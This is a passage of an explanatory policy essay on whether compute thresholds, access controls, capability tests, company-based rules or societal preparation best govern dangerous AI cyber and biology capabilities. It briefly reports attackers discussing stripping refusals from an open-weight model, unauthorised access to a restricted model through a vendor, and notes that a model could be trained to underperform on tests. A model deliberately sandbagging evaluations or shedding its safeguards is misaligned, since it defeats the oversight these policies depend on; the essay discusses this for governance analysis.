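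Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The policy writer Dean Ball described this dilemma in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Hyperdimensional in April 2024, before Hooker's essay. If the threshold rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If it stays where it is, it eventually covers much of the industry. Ball also pointed out that a bank still wants to grow even if it will face stricter rules above a certain size, but an AI developer already wants to cut its computing costs, and a threshold gives it another reason to do so. The leading developers have kept increasing their compute anyway, so this incentive probably matters most to companies just below a threshold.

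Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one that covers the top 5 to 10% of models on an index of several risk measures. This would keep the regulated share of models steady. But like Europe's capability standard, it could miss a small model that matched last year's flagship.

Some of her complaints are now out of date. In 2024 she worried that thresholds would be "decorative" because no released model had reached 10^26 FLOP. She also objected that the rules didn't explain how to count compute, but the European Commission has since explained how to count it for mixtures of experts and synthetic data.

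### The argument against access controls

1. A downloadable model matches the dangerous abilities of a restricted one.
2. Attackers can remove its refusals and afford to run it.
3. The restriction then stops few attackers, while honest users still lose access.

Joshua Saxe, who has spent his career in computer security, argued in June 2026 that this had already happened. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* is about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Before GLM-5.2, he wrote, criminals who wanted to use a leading model needed fake accounts and clever prompts, and the developer's logs could later expose their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 runs privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and Saxe thought that training away its refusals "should be trivial".

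Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the US Commerce Department shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over cyber risk. The two Anthropic models stayed offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *Model Panic*, a defence of open models by the R Street Institute, a think tank. The paper's main question is whether restricting a provider controls a dangerous ability or only "who can use it easily".

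Kapoor and Narayanan make the argument more generally in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They write that limits on release restrict companies and the public, not the people who cause the harm. They estimate that downloadable models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so a government that wanted lasting control would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to closed ones, and its demands would grow as models improved. They compare this with the controls on encryption software that the United States eventually rolled back. An article in Just Security concludes, more mildly, that restricting Mythos may slow the spread of its abilities but won't prevent it. At least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

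The argument is weakest on whether a downloadable model had matched the restricted one. Saxe cited reports that GLM-5.2 was as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, or nearly so, but he did not claim that it equalled Mythos, the model he wanted defenders to have. R Street relies partly on AISLE, a company that sells security tools and tried small open-weight models on flaws that Mythos had found. Fort writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the models "recovered much of the same analysis".

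But AISLE gave the models snippets of code with hints, as a critic pointed out in the online discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. Much of the work of finding a flaw is locating the right snippet in a large program. Stanislav Fort of AISLE called these tests "toy experiments" in the same discussion, and pointed instead to previously unknown flaws that the company had found in hardened software such as curl and OpenSSL. Those discoveries are better evidence that experts can do without Mythos, but they are less informative about criminals, who don't get AISLE's expertise when they download a model.

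The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more useful because the institute tested open and closed models itself. It found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable in cyber ability to Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older, but warned that this doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos. So by mid-2026, restrictions on cyber help at the level of Opus 4.5 had probably lost much of their purpose, but nobody had shown the same for help at the level of Mythos.

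Running a very large model also costs money. Nathan Lambert, who defends open-weight release in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, guessed that a model of Mythos's size would need about 100 H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. If he is right, a downloadable Mythos would help the best attackers, but not every teenager could afford to run it. A small model with the same abilities would remove that cost barrier, so the argument against access controls gets stronger as dangerous models shrink.

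Some controls hurt honest users more than others. The June shutdown took two models away from everyone, while a programme that checks identities can still give defenders access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argues that good defensive tools will also come from students, open-source enthusiasts and ordinary security engineers, who can't use a locked-down model. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, likewise argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that they give defenders the same class of abilities as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan are less opposed to restrictions, and accept that testing before release could give defenders more time.

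These critics disagree about open-weight models. Saxe treats GLM-5.2 as an emergency, while R Street wants the United States to produce more open models. Lambert calls it "a total blessing" that open models take 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones can do. He thus comes close to conceding that keeping the best models closed gives people time to prepare. He objects mainly to relying on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure.

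### Accepting one argument without the other

Someone could agree with Hooker about thresholds and still expect access controls to work on a closed model like Luna, because those controls don't depend on what the model cost to train.

Compute thresholds still cover large open-weight models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints after a developer has published the weights.

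GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* suggests that if models rely more on computation while answering users, training thresholds may become less useful, but open weights will also matter somewhat less. An attacker who downloads such a model still has to pay for the chips to run it well, so this shift would weaken the argument that open weights undermine access controls.

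Neither control works well once a dangerous ability is cheap to train and free to download. Toner expects many abilities to reach that point, often within a couple of years of first needing a world-class computing cluster. She still favours limited delays, to give society time to prepare. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds as "one tool among many", and *Beyond Training* accepts them as a first filter despite its criticisms. An imperfect filter can be worth keeping, so critics who want to abolish thresholds have to show that the errors do more harm than the filter does good.

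### What the view depends on

The most important unknown for compute thresholds is how fast the compute needed for a dangerous skill falls. Researchers mostly measure this decline on general benchmarks, and the compute needed for writing exploits or troubleshooting laboratory work may not fall at the same rate. It also matters whether distillation transfers these skills to small models or mainly raises their scores on ordinary tasks.

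The value of access controls similarly depends on how far downloadable models trail restricted ones in those same skills, which is unknown. Even a short delay could be valuable if defenders use it to repair the most exposed software, but without those repairs a long delay would achieve little.

Attackers' behaviour is harder to measure. R Street reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to strip GLM-5.2's safety controls, which shows interest but not successful use. Saxe himself argues that AI had produced no visible surge in successful attacks, partly because attackers could already break into most networks at will. If he is right, restricting Mythos prevented few attacks, but GLM-5.2 may also be less of an emergency than he thinks. He replies that a private AI agent would help criminals with many tasks besides finding new flaws, including fraud and moving through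 a network after a break-in. He expected the effects to appear before the end of 2026, and has said he would support locking down a frontier model if the evidence ever supported doing so.

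## The view that they still identify new risks and buy time

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, they say that more compute makes a model better at predicting text, which usually gives it more abilities, which usually bring more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They still defend thresholds because they would use them only to decide which models get a closer look.

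The argument for access controls is that if new dangers appear first in a few expensive models, restricting those models gives everyone else time to prepare before cheaper ones catch up. On this view, a cheap model reaching the High tier some months after a flagship would be expected and would not show that the controls had failed.

### Training compute as a first filter

Regulators need a way to choose which models to test for dangers. Heim and Koessler prefer compute, partly because an early estimate lets developers secure a model against theft during training. A cloud company can confirm the figure from its chip usage, without seeing the model's design or data. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a threshold at either level leaves out most small firms.

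Tests of what a model can do come closer to measuring risk, but they make a poor first filter. Nobody can run them before training, and small changes in a prompt can change the result. They can also miss abilities a model has, and a developer can pick flattering tests or train a model to underperform. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) adds that without a filter, every new model would need expensive testing, which would hurt start-ups most. That objection is weaker if a quick automated screen is enough for most models, as Anthropic judged it to be for Haiku 5.5.

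Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold can justify notifying the regulator, testing the model and taking temporary precautions, which the developer may drop if the tests find nothing. The test results should then determine which safeguards stay. If compute alone decided, a harmless model above the threshold would carry burdensome and unnecessary safeguards, while a dangerous one below it would have none. They compare the initial compute check to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological study.

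Some critics complain that better algorithms make any fixed threshold obsolete. Defenders of compute thresholds argue that the threshold should fall as algorithms improve, but by less if society has become less vulnerable in the meantime. If hospitals have repaired their software by the time a cheap model can attack it, that model poses less risk than the first model that could. Cheaper chips don't call for the same adjustment, because they let more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 operations without changing what such a model can do.

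### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why new dangers should appear first at large developers. A developer that spends i dollars gets b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Put together:

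p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. They note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

A simple example shows both effects. Suppose that each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes these rates. The cost of training a model to a given capability then falls by about three-quarters each year. Initially, 10^26 operations cost $70 million, a model with dangerous capability X would cost $400 million to train, and one with the harder capability Y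 would cost $6.4 billion. Three developers each have a fixed budget for a training run.

| Budget | Reaches X | Compute used to reach X | Reaches Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Year 1 | 2 × 10^26 | Year 3 |
| $6.25 million | Year 3 | 2.5 × 10^25 | Year 5 |
| $100,000 | Year 6 | 1 × 10^24 | Year 8 |

The cost of X falls to $100 million after one year and $6.25 million after three, when the mid-sized developer can afford it (the access effect). But by year 3 the large developer's $100 million buys what would have cost $6.4 billion at the start (the performance effect), so the large developer reaches Y just as the mid-sized developer reaches X.

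A larger developer's lead over a smaller one, in years, is the logarithm of the ratio of their budgets divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain in how far a dollar goes. If that gain is fourfold, a developer with 16 times the budget leads by log(16)/log(4), or two years. If the gain were tenfold, the lead would shrink to about 14 months. If the gain stayed fourfold but the larger developer doubled its budget every year, it would reach Y in year 2, and its lead on Y would grow to three years.

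Evidence from real models supports both effects. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Over the same period, major developers cut the compute needed for a modest score by a factor of 50.

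After allowing for the developer and the release date, though, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A regulator can therefore use compute to estimate roughly where the frontier is, but can badly misjudge a single model's performance that way.

### Catching the first arrival

In the example, the first model with capability X is above both the European and the Californian thresholds. The mid-sized developer's model is above only the European one, and the small group's is below both. The Californian threshold of 10^26 therefore misses the two later models, but the regulator could have known about X for two years or more by the time they appear. That warning depends on the testing that the threshold triggers, because a developer may not notice a dangerous ability until someone looks for it.

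Access controls then protect the large developer's lead. If the developer published its weights in year 1, the small group would have X five years early without training anything, and anyone who stole the weights would gain just as much. Pilz and his co-authors call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer".

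OpenAI's ratings mostly follow the predicted order, with a leading model reaching each tier before a cheaper one. Luna's rating shows that a dangerous capability has become cheaper to use, but it is an imperfect example of the access effect because OpenAI is one of the largest developers and still controls who uses the capability. A start-up that trained an equivalent model on a small budget would be much stronger evidence that the capability had spread.

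The first-arrival argument also leaves largely open how to handle later models. Transformer proposes raising the threshold whenever a new generation of models proves harmless. A rising threshold would miss smaller models that later gain dangerous abilities, a problem that Transformer explicitly sets aside.

### Dangers that appear first in smaller models

The argument fails if a small or specialised model is the first to have a dangerous ability. Biology has the clearest examples. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that researchers had search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly.

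Pilz and his co-authors acknowledge this exception. They put the training compute of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at only 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the lower threshold that Biden's executive order set for biological models. Heim and Koessler doubt that thresholds suit such tools at all, because data quality matters more than compute and thresholds would cover far too many developers. For biology, then, the defence applies mainly to general chatbots that could guide a novice.

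A general model could also perform better than its training compute suggests by reasoning for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) offers a rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about a fivefold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, yet its training compute would still fall below every threshold that triggers heavy duties. Ord adds that many methods stop helping well before that point, but he expected developers to keep raising the limit.

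Heim and Koessler had argued a year earlier that techniques applied after training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and that some of them work better on larger models. The remaining risk is that a developer spends heavily on inference with a model below the threshold. That also takes money, so a dangerous capability would probably still appear first at a well-funded developer, but the law would not identify that developer.

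Transformer suggests counting inference compute, or extending the rules to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. Ord sees a problem with the first idea, since whether the law covered a model would depend on how someone used it. The second would bring back the need to test models below the threshold.

### Dangers that need only an old capability

The performance effect matters less if the attacker doesn't need the best model. Gundlach and his co-authors doubt that the leaders' advantage will last in any case, because each further increase in compute improves text prediction by less. In their calculations, a developer that keeps raising its spending first pulls away from one with a fixed $1,000 budget, but the gap later closes. The gap peaks after a little over three years under their main assumptions, or after about ten with an older estimate of the returns to compute.

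A year later, some of the same researchers qualified this in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They prove that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap between rich and poor developers eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit, the gap can last or keep growing. The same two models can be close on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose a cheap model gets 98% of steps right and a flagship gets 99.9%. On a 100-step task where every step must succeed, the cheap model finishes 13% of the time (0.98^100) and the flagship 90% (0.999^100).

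How long compute controls remain useful depends on the harm. Helping a novice make a known pathogen may require only a fixed level of ability, and once a cheap model has it, further progress in the leading models does not reduce the danger. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that controls on compute can only delay such capabilities. Other harms may keep growing as better models let attackers hit more targets and adapt better to defenders. Controls on the leading models, which reach new capabilities first, therefore give longer-lasting protection against complex cyberattacks than against a novice following a known recipe.

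A lead in AI can still help against older capabilities if defenders use the stronger model. Pilz and his co-authors suggest using it to find flaws in software before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

### Using the lead time

Extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. Pilz and his co-authors want governments to require large developers to share what they learn about new dangers. They also want governments to use the critical period for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Toner would lengthen this period by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying wide release. In 2025, the year before Luna's release, she judged that the period had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

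Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, worry that a government relying on restrictions would neglect schools, hospitals and power grids, and that a single breakthrough in cheap training could then suddenly end the protection. This is a strong objection to relying on restrictions alone, but few of their defenders propose that. Heim, for example, co-wrote *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society must reduce the harm that widely available models can do. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a delay of a few months justifies the burden on honest users.

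Faster progress would shorten that time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in August 2026 that if AI systems automate AI research, defenders will have even less time in fields where attackers already have the advantage. In the worked example, if what a dollar buys grew a hundredfold each year instead of fourfold, the large developer's two-year lead over the mid-sized one would shrink to about seven months.

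## The view that rules should follow capability, companies or readiness

Heim and Koessler's filter does not catch a dangerous model below the threshold. Suppose that in December 2026 a company publishes the weights of a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 60% of the European threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, it would have cost about $4 million. The weights take up 100 gigabytes, so they fit on two H100 chips. Users then find that the model passes the capture-the-flag test that OpenAI uses for a High cyber rating.

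No compute threshold that imposes heavy duties covers this model, and nobody can take back the copies. Some people would therefore base duties on what a model can do. Others would regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI, whichever models they release. Still others expect such models to appear whatever the law says, and would use the time before then to make them less harmful.

### Duties that follow test results

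A rule based on tested capability would apply to the example model no matter how little it cost to train. It would treat Luna like Sol, and developers couldn't avoid it by distilling a larger model or by moving computation from training to inference. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to order a definition based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would write it in consultation with companies.

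Europe already has part of such a rule. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model below 10^25 FLOP can still count as posing systemic risk. It does so if tests show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, however little compute the model used. It also does so if the Commission decides that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to these.

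To make that decision, the European Commission has to consider a list of criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* shows that the first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. All three would probably count against designating a small model. But the Commission also says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive", which would support designating a model that can carry out attacks by itself.

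The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such a model has 60 independent experts, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority for an alert, so 31 members would have to agree if all 60 voted. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must wait at least six months after designation to ask for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

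The example model would be a difficult case. High-impact capabilities have to match those of the most advanced models, and by December 2026 the most advanced models had reached Critical in cyber. The provider could reasonably say that a model at the High level falls short. The Commission could argue that the model's impact was equivalent, but it measures impact partly by the number of registered users, and people who download a model don't have to register.

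If the Commission won that argument, the provider would have to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could also order the provider to withdraw the model from the European market, but existing copies would keep working. The Commission would have more influence over the provider's next model because, as Stan reports, it can evaluate models before release.

### Has the Commission used these powers?

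The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change but doesn't specify whether the number should rise or fall. Defenders of compute thresholds would lower it as algorithms improve. But Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. A higher threshold would put the example model even further below it.

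The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. In April, the Commission had not committed to changing it, despite requests from experts and governments, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But an internal document listed the criteria for designating models as "de-prioritized", according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

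The law also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. There is no clear public sign that it has done so, or that it has designated any model below the threshold.

The Commission's AI Office has been quicker to ask questions, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It still depends heavily on what companies choose to measure. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. In November, several civil society groups and researchers urged European leaders to build up the EU's capacity to verify companies'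 claims, for example about compute use and test results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their letter.

### Problems with relying on tests

Lawmakers would have to choose a test, and the choice could decide which models the rules cover. The August version of Luna passed OpenAI's capture-the-flag threshold but not its CVE-Bench threshold. Neither test measures the danger directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes a High model as one that can develop working remote exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. A model could solve many capture-the-flag puzzles and still be unable to do either.

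Tests can also understate what a downloadable model will do. Users can remove its refusals, connect it to hacking tools and run many copies together. The developer would have to test the model in all these ways before release, because it can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Capability scores can change faster than the rules. OpenAI's models rose from 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 to 76% that November. California's law requires the state to reassess its definitions only once a year.

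Relative to the size of the project, testing costs the most for developers of cheap models. If a full set of dangerous-capability tests cost $1 million, it would add about 25% to the cost of training the example model, but less than 0.2% to the cost of training a flagship model with 10^27 FLOP at the same 2024 prices.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball, whose 2024 essay attacked compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan also argue that if duties begin only when a test finds something dangerous, a developer has a reason not to look, whereas it can't avoid knowing its training compute in the same way. They add that the main purpose of regulating advanced AI, at least for now, is to find out how dangerous it is, so the law should apply before the answer is known. They would still consider a cautious rule for models that clearly show highly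 dangerous abilities.

Lawmakers could remove developers' incentive to avoid testing for dangerous capabilities by requiring tests of every general-purpose model above a low compute threshold. Europe's lighter duties already start at around 10^23 FLOP, which could be the cutoff for a quick dangerous-capability test. The test would have caught the example model before release if its developer obeyed European law. However, the requirement would bring back a compute threshold, though one about a hundred times lower.

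### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The amount is an example, and lawmakers could instead count only compute spending.

They compare AI developers to banks. Regulators can approve drugs individually because a drug usually stays the same after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its processes fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI developers similarly keep changing their models, the software around them and the safeguards.

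The case for this approach is strongest when a large company releases a small model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, although its training compute was probably below 10^26 FLOP. A law that covered OpenAI as a company would cover o3-mini, and Luna too, without anyone having to calculate their training compute. It also wouldn't matter whether a distilled model counts as a new model, which the European guidelines leave partly open. The law could require the company to regularly disclose any major new capability in anything it trains, stores or deploys.

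The law could also cover risks that don't come from a particular model. One of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples is a company that fails to protect a powerful algorithm from foreign spies. For cheap models, stolen algorithms could matter more than stolen weights, since a training method could help a rival build many dangerous models.

California and New York base their rules partly on the company, but their $500 million revenue test applies only to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. California also requires release reports only for models above that threshold, so if OpenAI trained Luna with less compute, it would not have to produce a report on Luna, however high its revenue.

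Revenue and research spending tests would also cover different companies. A laboratory with nothing to sell could spend $2 billion a year on research and not meet the revenue test, while a profitable software company could meet it with a modest AI budget.

According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering another company-based arrangement, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the courts.

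A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't see this as a serious obstacle, because courts and regulators already know how to treat closely linked companies as one. It would also be easy to notice, because so few companies work at the frontier.

Small developers are a much bigger problem. A company could train the example model 200 times in a year for less than $1 billion. If it also had no model above 10^26 FLOP, neither the state laws nor the proposed spending test would cover it. Lowering the limit to $10 million would catch more such companies, but it would undermine the proposal's main attraction of sparing start-ups and letting regulators concentrate on a handful of firms.

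American regulators might be unable to enforce such rules against a foreign laboratory, even if it spent enough to be covered. They can fine a Chinese developer's US business or restrict its sales, but a developer that gives its model away may have no US business or sales. Regulators could put pressure on American websites that host the model's weights, though users could still download them elsewhere.

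Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be adequate once models well behind the frontier are dangerous. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models. If only a few smaller firms made them, a second set of company rules might work for a while. Strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might achieve little without close international cooperation. They are more confident about heavy spending to protect critical infrastructure.

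### Preparing for the capability to spread

Helen Toner starts from that expectation. In her essay, she responds to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. She agrees about the danger but thinks the plan would fail because a given capability keeps getting cheaper.

She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year. Kapoor and Narayanan note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation,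 despite the advantage of a physical bottleneck.

The example model needs only two chips, so chip controls would hardly affect its users. Toner considers those controls useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters that train frontier models.

Toner would use the gap between the first dangerous model and widely available ones, her "adaptation buffer", to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues call the same kind of work societal adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. It includes measures to avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. A simplified formula shows why the combination matters:

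expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

If better policing, software and backups each halved one of these numbers, the expected harm would fall by seven-eighths, even though everyone could still download the model.

OpenAI made a similar argument about cyberattacks in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). It predicts that advanced cyber capabilities will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and treats American companies' current lead as temporary. OpenAI wants to turn that lead into a lasting advantage for defenders. It therefore opposes limiting the best models to very few partners, and favours wider access for defenders it has vetted. OpenAI also sells that access, so it has a commercial interest in widening it.

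### What preparation would involve

Defending against cyberattacks largely means finding and fixing flaws before attackers can use them. OpenAI's Aardvark tool scans a program's code for flaws and proposes patches, and OpenAI said it would offer it free to some non-commercial open-source projects. A patch then has to reach the machines that run the program. Many small hospitals, water utilities and school districts can't operate an advanced cyber model themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security companies and government-backed programmes. Toner adds training for infrastructure operators and plans for restoring services after a major attack.

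The value of a delay depends on how fast hospitals install patches. Suppose a tenth of hospitals run equipment whose maker no longer issues patches. Suppose also that, among the rest, the number still unpatched halves every two months, starting when the first model reaches High. GPT-5.3-Codex reached High in February 2026, ten months before the imagined release of the example model.

| Lead time | Hospitals still exposed |
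|---|---|
| 4 months | 33% |
| 10 months | 13% |
| 20 months | 10% |

On these invented but plausible numbers, going from four months to ten protects a further fifth of all hospitals. Another ten months protects very few more, because almost every hospital still exposed needs new equipment, which depends more on money than on time. Attackers could also concentrate on the hospitals still exposed, so the damage might fall proportionally less than the number of targets.

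The readiness approach can reduce the number of the example model's targets that are still vulnerable on the day of release. It places no duty on the model's developer, so it works equally well whether the developer is a start-up, a Chinese laboratory or a company that ignores the law. Its weakness is that nobody in particular has to do the work. For example, a hospital that delays a repair saves money now, while its patients bear much of the risk.

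For biology, Toner's list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check the customer. Screening can stop someone who has good instructions but still needs the DNA, whichever model wrote the instructions. Toner cites the screening rules in Biden's executive order, which Trump later revoked. Nearly all suppliers have to screen, because a buyer turned away by one can try another.

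She also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing broad-spectrum antivirals and a universal flu vaccine. She calls her list a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field.

### Harms that take longer to defend against

Some of these defences would take far longer than the few months a closed model's lead may provide. The first Covid-19 vaccines set a record by winning approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but more than a million people had died by then. Researchers have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades. Masks and disease monitoring are quicker to expand, but they limit outbreaks rather than prevent them.

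Toner accepts much of this objection. Defences may be too hard to build in time, or a new technique may suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She writes that if several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access permanently.

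Her position therefore depends partly on the controls she considers inadequate. She wants companies to keep new frontier models private for a while, and that delay is most valuable where defences are slow to build. A company that can patch its software in a week gains little from six more months, but a vaccine programme could use all of them. For the slowest defences, even a year's delay is too short, and governments would have to start building them before any model passes a test.

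## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Hooker, who argues against fixed thresholds, and Toner, who argues for preparing early, both assume that training a model to have a given dangerous ability takes less compute every year. Hardly anyone disputes this, but estimates of how fast the requirement falls range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would stay above the European threshold for more than three years at the slowest rate, but could drop below it within seven months at the fastest.

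### Why later models need less training compute

If a new method matches an old model's performance with a quarter of the training compute, researchers call that a fourfold gain in compute efficiency. Ho (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, argues that much of the recent gain comes from better data. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter the pages, adjust the mix of subjects and add text written by other models to teach particular skills. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs seem too similar to explain so large a gain.

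The biggest change in design was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this switch cut the compute needed for a given performance 352-fold at 2023 levels of training compute. Developers also learned to balance a model's size against its amount of training text. An influential rule from 2020 had made models too large for their data, and correcting it cut the compute needed by roughly another factor of four. Most of the other inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested each cut it by less than a factor of two.

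Training a small model for longer usually takes more compute than training a larger model to the same performance, but the small model takes less compute to run. Long training therefore helps an attacker who has little hardware, but it also moves the model closer to a compute threshold. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an open-weight Chinese model that uses 9.8 billion parameters per token and was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, or almost 3,000 tokens per active parameter. By the 6ND formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens), that took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

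Longer reasoning also improves performance. Ho cites an estimate that, on mathematics and science questions, it helped early reasoning models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

In the best-known older estimate, from a 2024 study that Ho co-wrote, the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year from 2012 to 2023. That estimate counts only gains from pre-training. Newer estimates also include some of the gains from later training, and most are of a faster fall.

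*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the fall in compute directly, by finding models that matched an earlier model's capability score with less compute. The median was about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the researchers call the method "quite unreliable".

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) used a similar method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of an index that averages ten benchmarks, Scher found the least compute any model had used to reach that level, then measured how quickly that minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave almost 60-fold. After considering other studies, Scher's overall guess was 20-fold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

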